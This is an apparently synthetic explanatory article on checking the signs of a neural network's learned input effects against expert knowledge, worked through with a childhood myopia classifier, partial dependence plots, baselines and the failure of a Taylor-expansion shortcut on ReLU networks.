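# Checking a neural network's learned input effects against expert knowledge by intervening on its inputs

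## What is being compared

A classifier is a program that takes measurements of a case, called inputs, and gives a score or probability for each class the case might belong to. When the classifier is a neural network, it is hard to tell from its weights how one input affects the output. An experiment can measure this effect by setting that input to a chosen value in every case, leaving the other inputs unchanged, and recording how the average output changes. Experts in the subject often have a view on which direction the output should move. Comparing the expected direction with the measured one checks the network in a way that measuring its accuracy does not.

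The effects a network learns sometimes disagree with expert knowledge. In *Robust and interpretable unit level causal inference in neural networks*, Jin, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict which schoolchildren in the Chinese city of Anyang would become myopic (short-sighted). One of its 16 inputs is how often a child has carbonated drinks. When the researchers raised that input, the output for "myopic" fell and the output for "not myopic" rose. Surveys of children suggest the opposite. In *Consumption of Commercial Non-Alcoholic Beverages Is Associated with Refractive Changes*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a cohort of 5,199 children in Shanghai and found that those who had carbonated drinks more than three times a week had 37% higher odds of myopia than those who never had them.

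This may be the contradiction it appears to be, but the three claims involved are about different things. The network result is about a computer program, the survey result is about which children have myopia, and the belief that soda is bad for the eyes is about what would happen to a child who drank more of it.

### Three quantities

Y is the outcome (1 for a myopic child, 0 for any other), and X is the number of carbonated drinks the child has each week. The effect in the world is how the average outcome, E[Y | do(X = a)], changes with a. The do(...) notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation and denotes an intervention, in which someone sets X to a regardless of what it would otherwise have been. To measure this effect directly, researchers would have to randomly assign children a weekly number of drinks and then wait some years.

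The association in the data is how E[Y | X = a] changes with a. E[Y | X = a] is the average outcome among children who have that many drinks, and these children may differ from the rest in many ways besides how much soda they drink. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) repeats the standard example that drownings rise with ice cream sales, although ice cream does not cause drowning. Hot weather increases both, which makes it a confounder, a variable that influences both the input and the outcome. Age could be a confounder for soda. The myopic children in Shanghai were on average 10.60 years old at the start of the study and the others 7.74, so if older children also buy more soda, soda will be associated with myopia even if it has no effect on the eye. Zheng and colleagues adjusted for age, household finances, time outdoors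 and several other variables. This deals with the confounders they measured, but they still describe the evidence on drinks and myopia as inconclusive.

When an input is randomly assigned, its association with the outcome matches its effect. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the standard argument. If chance alone decides X, the cases with X = a are a fair sample of all cases, so observing that value and imposing it give the same distribution of outcomes. Without randomisation, association and effect can differ widely, though association is still a rough guide to effect. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on simulated systems, where the true effects are known. In ten of its eleven families of systems, an estimate based on the plain correlation between input and outcome correlated with the true effects at only 0.60 to 0.68, and in the remaining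 family at 0.86.

The learned effect is the way E[Ŷ | do(X = a)] changes with a, where Ŷ is the network's output. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) draws Ŷ and the real outcome Y as separate points in one causal diagram. An input can have an arrow to Ŷ but none to Y, because the network may use any number it receives. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) similarly separates an object's real feature from the number a program receives for it. Changing the number entered for a person's soda consumption does not change how much soda that person drinks.

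Even for a computer program, an intervention and an association can give different answers. Janzing and colleagues consider a program that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns x₁. In their data, x₁ and x₂ always agree, and both values are equally common. The output is therefore 1 whenever x₂ is 1 and 0 whenever x₂ is 0, a perfect association. But if x₂ is set to 1 in every case and x₁ is left as recorded, the output averages ½, and it also averages ½ if x₂ is set to 0. The average stays the same because the program ignores x₂, which the association alone could not reveal.

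The soda example therefore compares a belief about the effect in the world with a measurement of the learned effect. Kancheti and colleagues call the belief a domain prior, meaning a property, such as a sign or a shape, that experts expect the true effect to have. The association matters because a network learns by adjusting its weights to fit the patterns in its data. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) points out that nothing guarantees that those patterns reflect the causal structure behind them.

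People run these quantities together all the time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the confusion pervasive and quotes from published applied papers, including the statement that one input matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon" when the authors had only examined a model. There are conditions under which the step from model to world is sound. Cheng and colleagues prove that an input's average effect on the output is nonzero exactly when the input is a direct cause of the real outcome, provided that:

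- the data include every relevant variable;
- no input is a consequence of the outcome;
- the statistical dependences in the data match the causal diagram;
- the model reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data precisely.

Few medical data sets will meet the condition on unobserved variables, and the theorem covers whether an effect exists but not its sign. Jin and colleagues are careful to describe the causal paths they find as attribution patterns inside the model.

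### The network as a set of equations

Their network is small enough to describe in full. The 16 inputs feed 12 units, those feed 8 more, and those feed 2 output units. Each unit in the two middle layers takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it and replaces any negative result with zero. The two output units produce one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

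p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With logits of 2 for "myopic" and 0 for "not myopic", the probabilities come to about 0.88 and 0.12.

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, observe that such a network already has the form of a structural causal model. A structural causal model has an equation for each variable in a system, showing which other variables it depends on and how. It also includes outside factors, which the equations don't explain and which follow some probability distribution. The intervention do(x = a) replaces the equation for x with x = a and leaves every other equation unchanged.

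In a feedforward network, numbers pass in one direction from layer to layer, so each unit is a function of the units in the previous layer. These functions are the equations. Only the inputs depend on outside factors, which here means whatever in the children's lives produced the recorded values. Chattopadhyay and colleagues then remove the middle layers by substitution. They put the formula for each unit of the last middle layer into the formula for the output, do the same with the layer before, and continue down to the inputs. This leaves one equation per class, which in the myopia case has the form y = f(x₁, ..., x₁₆). The substitution does not change the effect of any input on any output.

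Anyone who has the network's weights has its equation, but nobody can write down the corresponding equation for a child's eye. This makes experiments on networks much easier than experiments on people. Kancheti and colleagues note that the network's output has no noise term, since the same inputs always give the same output. A hidden confounder also can't disturb the link between an input and the output, because the output depends only on the inputs and the experimenter can see all of them. The experimenter can run the same child's record through the network with one drink a week and again with five, but can't observe the same child growing up under both conditions.

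Plain averaging also takes little computation, because it needs only one run of the network per case for each value tested. Jin and colleagues had 2,748 complete records from children followed for six years, and a soda scale from 1 to 5. The whole experiment would therefore take 13,740 runs of a very small network, which a laptop finishes in seconds.

The result is exact for the network and the cases averaged, but the experimenter must still decide how to treat the other inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that no input causes another, although several inputs may share a common cause. Under that assumption, it makes sense to change one input and leave the rest as recorded. The assumption fails in an example from Kancheti and colleagues, where owning a dog leads a person to walk more, and walking lowers body weight. Miles walked is then a mediator, a variable through which one variable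 affects another, and the experimenter has to decide whether to change it along with the number of dogs.

### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

A network can predict well without having the right effects, as an example from Raskutti and colleagues shows. Suppose two inputs are always equal and the outcome equals both. The function f = x₂ predicts perfectly, and x₁ has no effect on its output. The function f = ½x₁ + ½x₂ also predicts perfectly, but in it x₁ has a positive effect. The example can be extended to f = 2x₂ − x₁, which is also perfect on such data but in which x₁ has a negative effect. All three functions give the same predictions on any test set from the same source, because they differ only where x₁ and x₂ differ, which never happens in the data. Real inputs are seldom exact copies of each other, but many overlap heavily, and the more they overlap, the less accuracy constrains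 their separate effects.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues found a mild version of this in a trained network. They generated sequences in which only the first three numbers carried information about the class, and trained a network to classify them with 98.94% accuracy. Their method gave the third number an effect of zero, which looked like a mistake, so they replaced each of the three numbers in turn with random noise across a million test sequences. Replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions, the second changed 9, and the third changed none. The network did not use the third number, although it was informative, because the other two were enough.

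A network can also learn an effect that an input should not have. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026), models gave substantial weight to a personnel variable with no causal link to the outcome, and correspondingly less to the other variables. They did well on the test set but badly on what-if questions. Kancheti and colleagues describe how a network can learn an effect with the wrong sign. If the training data contain only fit, very active runners who eat a great deal, the network may learn that a high calorie intake goes with a low body mass index. Test cases drawn from the same runners would fit this pattern, so the error would show only when the network was used on someone who eats as much but does not run.

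In the myopia study, accuracy is even weaker evidence about the effect the network learned for soda. Jin and colleagues count a child as myopic if the child's refraction (the eye's focusing error, measured after drops that relax the focusing muscles) is −0.5 dioptres or below, and refraction is itself one of the 16 inputs. A network can classify most children correctly from that input and the closely related eye measurements. Their network and ordinary logistic regression both reached an accuracy of about 0.93. Whether the soda input slightly raises or lowers the output probably makes little difference to that figure.

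### What a sign test asks

Many tools for explaining a classifier rank its inputs by importance. One common method shuffles an input's values among the cases and records how much worse the predictions become. If shuffling the soda column lowers accuracy by one percentage point, that doesn't show whether soda raises or lowers the myopia output. Raskutti and colleagues' general definition of relevance also leaves out direction, since relevance is zero for an irrelevant input and positive for any other. Some methods give a signed contribution for each case, but the usual overall ranking averages the sizes of those contributions, which removes the sign.

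A ranking can also miss a cause. Flaxman and colleagues simulate a chain in which X₁ changes X₂ and X₂ changes the outcome. X₁'s standard importance score is very low because X₁ adds nothing to a prediction that already uses X₂, even though changing X₁ would change the outcome a good deal.

A sign test checks whether the output for a given class goes up or down as an input goes up. Experts can say in advance which way the real outcome should move, and the network's learned effect may contradict their prediction. By contrast, hardly any eye doctor could say whether soda should rank sixth or ninth among 16 inputs. Cheng and colleagues imagine two models of protein production that are equally accurate but respond to different inputs, and suggest that biologists trust the one whose inputs fit what they know. Checking the sign as well makes that comparison stricter, since a model can respond to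 the right input in the wrong direction. However, a sign doesn't show how large an effect is, and even an effect close to zero has one. Jin and colleagues left white meat out of their comparison because its effect was negligible.

The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Pick an input and write down which way experts expect the real outcome to move when it rises, and on what evidence.
2. Decide whether the other inputs stay as recorded or move with it.
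3. Set the input to a series of values across its range, in every case, and average the network's output for each class at each value.
4. Subtract a baseline, usually the mean of those averages, and read off the direction for each class.
5. Compare that direction with the one written down at the start.
6. If they differ, look for the reason in the training data, the network, the estimate and the experts' own evidence before calling any of them wrong.

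## Writing expert knowledge as a prediction that can fail

A statement such as "soda is bad for children's eyes" leaves out how much soda, which children and how large an effect, so a determined reader could reconcile it with almost any curve a network produces. The first step of the procedure is to restate it as a prediction that could turn out to be false when compared with the curve.

Kancheti and colleagues formally define a domain prior as a property that an input's true causal effect satisfies. An expert can state one without knowing the whole curve E[Y | do(X = a)]. For instance, "the output rises" means that the curve's slope is positive at every value of a.

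Taken literally, this definition makes every prior true. Kancheti and colleagues assume that the expert is right and leave checking the priors to later work. This suits their aim of training networks that obey priors. In a test, the assumption hides the possibility that a mismatch comes from a mistaken expert, so a tester should treat the prior as a claim that may be wrong and ask what supports it.

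Most priors take one of a few forms, and Kancheti and colleagues give examples of each:

- **Zero effect:** the curve is flat. Race should not change a loan decision. (This is a demand on the network more than a belief about the world.)
- **Rising or falling:** a higher test score improves a student's chance of admission.
- **Diminishing returns:** each extra employee adds to a factory's output, but less than the one before.
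- **U-shape:** both low and high values raise the outcome, as with diastolic blood pressure.
- **J-shape:** the curve is low at first and climbs steeply later, as with body mass index and mortality.

They also pair some shapes with formulas, but whether a formula produces the intended shape depends on the range of t. For diminishing returns they use −at³ + bt², with a and b positive. If a and b are both 1, this curve rises faster and faster from t = 0 to t = 1/3, rises more and more slowly until t = 2/3, and then falls, so it has diminishing returns only between 1/3 and 2/3. Their formula for a U-shape, at², produces a U only if the range includes both negative and positive values, because it only rises when t is positive.

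### What to fix before looking at the network

Before anyone runs the experiment, the written prior should state:

1. the class whose output it concerns;
2. the sign or shape;
3. the range of input values over which it holds;
4. the population;
5. whether it concerns a direct or a total effect;
6. the smallest change in the output that counts.

Specifying the class is simple in the myopia network because its two probabilities sum to one, so a prior about "myopic" is also a prior about "not myopic". If the classes were "none", "mild" and "severe", a claim that soda raises the risk of myopia would not specify which output should rise.

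Carbonated drinks show why a prediction should state the range it covers. Zheng and colleagues found higher odds of myopia only among children who had them more than three times a week. A network whose output stays flat up to three drinks a week and rises after that agrees with their result, but it would fail a test against a prior that the output rises everywhere.

Kancheti and colleagues illustrate direct and total effects with a drug that lowers body mass index and also changes how much people exercise. If the researchers give everyone in the trial a free gym membership, they hold exercise at an adequate level and measure a direct effect of the drug. If they leave people's exercise alone, they measure the total effect, which includes the drug's effect through exercise. The same distinction applies to height in the myopia data. Jin and colleagues trace height's effect through the length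 of the eye, because taller children have longer eyes and longer eyes are more often myopic. The total effect of height should then be positive, but its direct effect, with eye length held fixed, should be close to zero. A tester cannot work out from the statement "taller children are more often myopic" which of these to expect.

The smallest effect that counts is hard to set because epidemiologists report odds ratios and networks output probabilities. The odds ratio for frequent soda drinkers in Shanghai is 1.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.13 to 1.65. At the start of that study 37.9% of the children were myopic, which is odds of 0.61. Multiplying those odds by 1.37 gives 0.84, or a probability of 45.5%. The ends of the interval give 40.9% and 50.2%. The low end is three percentage points above the starting 37.9%, so three points is a defensible minimum for soda. If the network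 also receives the child's refraction and the experimenter leaves it as recorded, the output may well change by less than that, since most of soda's effect on myopia would have to pass through refraction. It is better to account for this before seeing the curve than to use it afterwards to excuse a failed prediction.

### Grading the evidence

Agreement with a well-supported prior is stronger evidence than agreement with a guess, so each prior needs a grade for how well it is supported. Randomised trials rank highest because they assign the input at random. Cohort studies, which follow the same people over time, can show that soda drinking came before myopia, but confounders may still explain the association. Cross-sectional surveys measure everything at one moment, so they often can't show whether reading caused a child's myopia or the myopia led the child to read more. Biological arguments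 without data on the input itself rank last.

A grade applies to one specific claim. Time outdoors has the best evidence among the habits in the myopia data, but its grade drops quickly as the claim gets narrower. *Time outdoors prevents myopia in hyperopic children* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) cites randomised trials in which more time outdoors reduced the number of children who became myopic by between 11% and 52%. In one Chinese trial, summarised in *Photobiomodulation Therapy*, adding 40 minutes of outdoor activity at school lowered the incidence of myopia over three years. *Exposure-response association between outdoor activity time and myopia risk in Chinese children*, a pooled analysis of many studies, also links more time outdoors to less myopia in surveys, cohorts and trials, although surveys make up most of its material.

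Chen and colleagues then returned to a Shanghai trial to see which children benefit from time outdoors. Children aged 6 to 9 had worn smartwatches that recorded their time outdoors. Of 3,194 children without myopia, 1,825 were hyperopic (long-sighted) and 1,369 were premyopic (refraction between −0.50 and +0.75 dioptres). Children's eyes tend to shift towards myopia as they grow. Among the hyperopic children, this shift was smaller with more time outdoors, up to about two hours a day, where the benefit levelled off. Those who spent more than two hours outdoors shifted 0.07 dioptres less in a year than those who spent an hour or less (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.13). Among the premyopic children, the relationship was J-shaped, and no group differed significantly from the one with the least time outdoors. The difference for those who spent more than two hours outdoors was 0.04 dioptres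 (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.14).

A myopia classifier's accuracy matters most for premyopic children, 31.0% of whom became myopic within the year, compared with 0.3% of hyperopic children.

Although the data come from a randomised trial, Chen and colleagues regrouped the children by the time they actually spent outdoors, regardless of trial arm, so the comparison is no longer randomised and may be confounded. They also discuss conflicting evidence from a Taiwanese trial, in which 19.6% of premyopic children became myopic in the group with more outdoor time, compared with 37.8% of the controls. For the main Shanghai trial, Review of Optometry's *Outdoor time especially benefits nonmyopic children* reports a smaller effect than the researchers had expected, perhaps because the children did not gain enough time outdoors. The prior that myopia falls with time outdoors is well supported for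 a mixed group of children who are not yet myopic, but any prior about premyopic children alone deserves a much lower grade.

**Near work**, meaning reading, writing and other close-up tasks, has been suspected of causing myopia for longer, but the evidence is weaker. Huang, Chang and Wu (2015), in *The Association between Near Work Activities and Myopia in Children*, reviewed fifteen cross-sectional studies, ten of which linked more near work to more myopia. *Near work, outdoor activity, and myopia in children in rural China* surveyed 572 children. Those with myopia did 5.0 hours of near work a day and the others 4.7, but there was no overall association after adjustment for age, parents' refraction and other factors. Age may explain part of the disagreement between studies. *A review on the epidemiology of myopia in school children worldwide* describes a study in which near work was a risk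 factor for 6-year-olds but not for 12-year-olds. Trials could settle the question, but according to *Myopia and daylight* they are scarce because it is hard to make participants keep to a set routine and to check that they do.

*Near Work Related Parameters and Myopia in Chinese Children* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,770 seventh-graders, with an average age of 12.7, in the Anyang Childhood Eye Study, which also supplied the myopia network's data. It found no association between total time spent on near work and refraction (P = 0.83), but reading for more than 45 minutes without a break was associated with myopia (odds ratio 1.4). The network receives total hours, the measure that showed no association, and has no input for unbroken reading. These pupils were older than the first-graders whose records trained the network, and near work may matter more at the younger age. A rising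 curve is therefore still a reasonable guess, but a network that fails to show one contradicts little expert knowledge.

The same survey shows why a significant association is not enough to justify a prior. Children who used a fluorescent desk lamp had 1.5 times the odds of myopia of those who used an incandescent one, a larger odds ratio than for unbroken reading. Their parents were also more often myopic. Li and colleagues adjusted for parental myopia, but households that buy different lamps may differ in other ways too.

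The evidence on **carbonated drinks** comes from surveys and the Shanghai cohort. For the expected effects of drinks and eggs, Jin and colleagues cite four works, including a 2024 survey of school students in Shenyang. According to Zheng and colleagues, that survey of 6,974 students found that sugar-sweetened drinks may be associated with a higher risk of myopia. That category is much broader than carbonated drinks, and results from Zheng and colleagues' own cohort suggest that the difference matters. Drinking "other" sugary drinks, such as sweetened tea and coffee, one to three times a week was associated with slightly lower odds of myopia (odds ratio 0.89), while drinking sugar-free drinks at the same frequency was associated with higher odds (1.32). If sugar were the cause, we would expect the opposite. Frequent soda drinkers also had significantly more myopic refraction, but only in the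 left eye. A drink is unlikely to harm only one eye, so this effect seems to be at the limit of what the study could detect.

The evidence for **eggs** is even weaker. Another of the four cited works, Kim and Choi (2024), *Association between dietary nutrient intake and prevalence of myopia in Korean adolescents*, is a survey of Korean teenagers that compares the intake of 14 nutrients but does not list eggs. The myopic teenagers did consume more cholesterol, 350 mg a day against 251 mg. Eggs are rich in cholesterol, but so are other foods, so attributing the difference to eggs is guesswork.

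Two surveys of whole diets don't support a positive sign for eggs, but they don't justify a negative one either, because neither isolates eggs. *Association Between Dietary Patterns and Myopia Among Children and Adolescents* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied schoolchildren in Tianjin and found no significant association between myopia and a diet heavy in refined grains and eggs, according to The Ophthalmologist's *Could diet help prevent myopia*. *Dietary Patterns and Associations with Myopia in Chinese Children* (Yin, Gan and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 7,423 children aged 10 and 11. Diets rich in whole foods, including eggs, were associated with a lower risk of myopia, according to Examine's *How could diet affect myopia*.

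Pooled results also need checking against their sources. Xu (2025), in *Association between nutritional factors and myopia in adolescents*, combines several nutrient surveys and concludes that protein may protect against myopia. For the Korean survey, Kim and Choi report average protein intakes of 84.74 ± 0.20 grams a day for the 15,843 myopic teenagers and 80.85 ± 0.53 for the 2,234 others, but Xu's table swaps the two figures. Kim and Choi's version is almost certainly right, since the larger group should have the smaller margin of error. An expert who based a prior about protein on the pooled result would repeat the error.

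For **pulse rate**, Jin and colleagues argue from biology. They expect a faster pulse to go with less myopia, possibly because more blood reaches the eye. The works they cite are about blood flow in the eye, physical exercise, and the small change in eye pressure at each heartbeat, and none is about heart rate itself.

### Why the prior has to come first

Suppose an analyst looks at the curve for eggs before choosing a prior. If the "myopic" output rises, the analyst can cite the Korean cholesterol figures. If it falls, the analyst can cite the work of Yin and colleagues on whole-food diets, and if it stays flat, the Tianjin survey. Every outcome agrees with some expert knowledge, so the analyst learns nothing about the network from the agreement.

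Picking the expected signs after seeing the curves makes a perfect score more likely by chance. If a network's effects have random signs, each equally likely to be up or down, the network will match five signs fixed in advance with probability (1/2)⁵, about 3%. If the analyst picks two of the five after seeing the curves, those two always match, and the probability of a perfect score rises to (1/2)³, or 12.5%. If the analyst picks all five afterwards, the probability is 100%.

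Leaving out inconvenient inputs inflates the score in the same way. Jin and colleagues left red meat out of their assessment of the network because the literature was inconclusive. That is a sound reason, but it applies equally to eggs. They write that they cross-referenced the ophthalmic literature for each major result, which leaves it unclear whether they set the expected signs before seeing the results. In their favour, they report several mismatches, and an analyst who chose the expected signs to match the curves would have had none.

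A subtler version of the problem arises when an expert supplies only the shape of an effect. Kancheti and colleagues then choose the constants in the formula that give the best accuracy on held-out data. This is reasonable in training, but in a test the prediction would be partly fitted to the data meant to check it.

Writing a dated note before plotting the first curve is enough to prevent all this. The table below is an example for five of the network's inputs. Every row concerns the "myopic" output in primary-school children, and a change of less than three percentage points across the input's range counts as no effect. All effects are total effects, because the trials and surveys did not hold eye growth fixed. The table predicts no sign for eggs, so the test excludes them.

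| Input | Expected change as the input rises | Range | Type of effect | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time outdoors | Falls, then levels off | Levels off near 2 hours a day | Total | Randomised trials | Strong for mixed groups, weak for premyopic children |
| Near work, total hours | Rises | All recorded values | Total | Surveys that disagree | Weak |
| Carbonated drinks | Rises | Above 3 times a week | Total | One cohort, and surveys of sugary drinks | Weak to moderate |
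| Eggs | No sign justified | None | Total | Surveys of nutrients and whole diets | Very weak |
| Pulse rate | Falls | All recorded values | Total | Argument from blood flow in the eye | Very weak |

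## Estimating the average effect of setting one input

For a small network, plain averaging over the recorded cases is the simplest and best way to estimate a learned effect. Published studies often use more elaborate methods. Jin and colleagues, for example, used an approximation that can get the direction of an effect wrong on the kind of network they trained.

### The direct method

The tester starts with a table that has one row per case and one column per input. To get the curve for soda, the tester then takes these steps:

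1. Choose a grid of values for soda.
2. Copy the table and write the first grid value in the soda column of every row.
3. Run the network on every row and keep the output for each class.
4. Average each class's output over the rows.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other grid values.
6. Subtract a baseline from each class's averages.

For n cases, the average in step 4 for class k is

Ê[Ŷ_k | do(xᵢ = a)] = (1/n) Σ_j f_k(a, the other inputs of case j)

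where f_k is the network's output for class k.

The soda scale has only five values, so the grid can include all of them. Pulse rate runs from 52 to 140 beats a minute, so the tester has to choose the points. Equal spacing places points as densely above 130, where there are probably few children, as in the crowded middle. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) repeats earlier advice to use quantiles, so that each step of the grid covers the same number of cases. With either spacing, the ends of the curve are less trustworthy because the network saw little data there, and because overwriting a column can produce combinations of inputs that never occur, as *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns.

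The tester also has to choose which cases to average over. Some practitioners use the training cases because there are more of them, while others insist on held-out cases because a network may have memorised its training cases. Heiß and colleagues compared the two in simulations where they knew the true curves. They trained well-tuned and overfitted versions of two kinds of model on data sets of 1,250 and 10,000 cases. Averaging over the training cases caused no noticeable bias in the estimated curves, even for the overfitted models, and made the estimates slightly steadier because there were more cases to average. Neither kind of model was a neural network, but the result suggests that averaging over all 2,748 children is reasonable.

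### The baseline

Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the average causal effect as

ACE(a) = E[Ŷ | do(xᵢ = a)] − baseline

Their usual baseline is the average of the curve over the input's range, weighting every value equally. They reason that, without other information, whoever sets the input is equally likely to pick any value. If the tester knows which values people are more likely to pick, the tester can weight the average accordingly. Experts can also choose one reference value, such as the lowest soda intake, and measure effects relative to it.

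The table below compares three baselines for an invented soda curve. The weighted average assumes that 60% of children are at level 1, 20% at level 2, 10% at level 3 and 5% at each of the top two levels.

| Soda level | Average output for "myopic" | ACE, equal weights (baseline 0.440) | ACE, weighted by children (baseline 0.413) | ACE, level 1 as reference (baseline 0.400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
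| 1 | 0.400 | −0.040 | −0.013 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.410 | −0.030 | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| 3 | 0.430 | −0.010 | +0.017 | +0.030 |
| 4 | 0.460 | +0.020 | +0.047 | +0.060 |
| 5 | 0.500 | +0.060 | +0.087 | +0.100 |

Changing the baseline moves the whole curve up or down but keeps its shape. In every column, the ACE rises by 0.10 from the lowest level to the highest. But the sign of the ACE at level 3 depends on the baseline, so a sign test should check whether the curve rises or falls, not whether a particular value is above zero.

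This matters for reading the plots in the myopia study, where Jin and colleagues draw a dotted line at the input value whose ACE is zero. That line doesn't necessarily mark a threshold between safe and harmful values. A continuous curve has to cross its own average somewhere, so with this baseline the ACE is zero at some value even for an input whose effect has no threshold.

Their formula for a continuous input also differs from the definition above. It sets the ACE equal to the baseline, which is the average of the curve over the input's range, so each input gets a single number with no direction. Their plots do subtract the baseline from the curve, so they show the ACE in the usual sense.

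ACEs are easier to compare with medical evidence when an expert chooses the reference value. For example, Zheng and colleagues compared frequent soda drinkers with children who never had soda, and an ACE measured relative to the lowest soda level makes nearly the same comparison.

### Partial dependence and the back-door formula

Statisticians have used the curve from step 5 since 2001, when Jerome Friedman introduced it as the partial dependence plot. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that its formula is the same as one that Pearl had published in 1993 for estimating effects in the world from observational data. Pearl's back-door adjustment formula is

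E[Y | do(X = a)] = Σ_c E[Y | X = a, C = c] P(C = c)

Here C is a set of other variables. The formula averages the outcome at X = a within each group of cases that share the same values of C, then averages these results across groups, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. If the network's output is a good estimate of E[Y | X = a, C = c] and C contains all the other inputs, the formula is the calculation in step 4.

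A partial dependence plot can therefore estimate a real effect, but only if the network predicts well and C satisfies two conditions:

- No variable in C is a consequence of X.
- C blocks every back-door path from X to Y. A back-door path is a chain of causal arrows connecting X and Y that starts with an arrow pointing into X, such as X ← household income → Y.

Zhao and Hastie apply this to data on house prices and air pollution in 506 areas of Boston. They assume that pollution does not cause any of the other inputs, such as the crime rate or the number of rooms, and that these inputs block all back-door paths. Under those assumptions, the plots from three different models suggest that pollution hardly affects prices until it reaches a fairly high level, and then lowers them. Zhao and Hastie still leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from a confounder that the data do not include.

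Soda in the myopia network probably fails both conditions, so the soda curve is not an estimate of soda's effect on children. If soda affects how the eye grows, it also affects refraction and eye length, which are both inputs. Household finances, which Zheng and colleagues adjusted for, are not among the 16 inputs, so a back-door path through them stays open.

The estimate can still be correct for the learned effect, because hidden confounders cannot distort effects on the network's own output. Zhao (2024) notes in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"* that this interpretation still requires an assumption about how the inputs affect one another.

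If the output is the sum of a part that depends only on soda and a part that depends only on the other inputs, the partial dependence plot recovers the soda part exactly, apart from a constant. Averaging the output over only the children who drink a given amount of soda generally does not recover it.

### The Taylor shortcut

Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid the direct average because running all the training data again for every grid value takes time, and because they expect the average to be unreliable when there are many inputs.

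The second reason is weak. Heiß and colleagues show that the variance of the average is the variance of the individual outputs divided by n, a formula that does not include the number of inputs. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5. With 2,748 children, the standard error is at most about 0.5/√2748, or just under one percentage point.

Their alternative replaces the many recorded cases with one average case and a correction. Let μ be the list of average inputs, except that the tested input has the value a. Near μ, a smooth function f is close to its second-order Taylor expansion:

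f(x) ≈ f(μ) + ∇f(μ)ᵀ(x − μ) + ½(x − μ)ᵀH(x − μ)

The gradient ∇f(μ) lists the slopes of the output with respect to each input. The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives, which show how those slopes change. When we average both sides over all cases, the middle term disappears because deviations from a mean average to zero. This leaves

E[Ŷ | do(xᵢ = a)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ tr(H × Cov)

Cov is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The tested input is fixed at one value, so its row and column in Cov are zero. The rest of Cov comes directly from the training data, assuming no input causes another.

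The shortcut is exact for functions that are at most quadratic. For example, if f = x₂² and x₂ is +1 or −1 equally often, the true average of f is 1. The mean of x₂ is 0, so f(μ) = 0. The second derivative is 2 and the variance of x₂ is 1, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1. Adding this to f(μ) gives the true average.

For each grid value, the shortcut needs roughly one pass through the network per input, and the direct method needs one per case, according to Chattopadhyay and colleagues. For soda in the myopia network, that is about 80 passes instead of 13,740, though either takes negligible compute for a network of that size.

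The Hessian becomes expensive when there are many inputs, as with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each image has 784 pixels. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore estimate the correction without computing the whole Hessian. They break the covariance matrix into separate directions of variation, move the average input a tiny distance ε forwards and backwards along each direction v, and calculate

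[f(μ + εv) + f(μ − εv) − 2f(μ)] / ε²

This approximates the second derivative along v, and summing over all directions gives the trace. On a network with four hidden layers trained on MNIST, each computation took 0.04 seconds, compared with 3.04 seconds for the exact Hessian.

The 76-fold gain compares two ways of computing the shortcut's correction term, so it doesn't show that the shortcut is faster than direct averaging. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also plot the fast correction against the exact one and find almost perfect agreement, but this does not test whether either version gives the true average. With 784 directions, the fast version evaluates the network on up to 1,569 inputs per grid value. Averaging over a random sample of about 1,500 images would take about as much computation and would not need a Taylor expansion.

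The last stage fits a polynomial to the estimates at the grid values, which gives the ACE at any other value without further runs. A Bayesian procedure selects the polynomial's degree, and integrating the polynomial over the range gives the baseline. Fitting a polynomial is useful when an input has many possible values, but it can distort a curve that bends sharply. Suppose the true effects at soda levels 1 to 5 are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. The best-fitting quadratic gives 0.03, −0.11, 0.17, 0.89 and 2.03, so it falls between levels 1 and 2, where the true curve is flat. With only five values, the tester can plot the five averages instead.

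### Why the shortcut fails on ReLU networks

The Taylor expansion assumes a smooth function, but the middle-layer units of the myopia network use ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a corner at zero. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) explain in *SmoothHess* that the logits of a network built from such units are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Where the linear pieces meet, the Hessian does not exist in the ordinary sense, a problem that *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also describes.

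For a logit, the correction term is therefore zero, and the shortcut reduces to f(μ), the network's output for one average case. In Anyang, 57.8% of the children were boys, so the average child has a gender value of about 0.58. The network's output for this imaginary child need not be close to its average output for real children.

A small example shows how large the error can be. Let the logit for "myopic" be f = |x₁ + x₂|, which a ReLU network can compute exactly with two units, one for x₁ + x₂ and one for −x₁ − x₂. Let x₂ be +1 or −1 equally often. When the tester sets x₁ to a, the true average is

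½|a + 1| + ½|a − 1|

For any a between −1 and 1, this equals ½(a + 1) + ½(1 − a) = 1, so x₁ has no effect on the logit on average in this range. The shortcut sets x₂ to its average, 0, and gives |a|. Its plot is a V that falls as a goes from −1 to 0 and rises as a goes from 0 to 1, although the true curve is flat.

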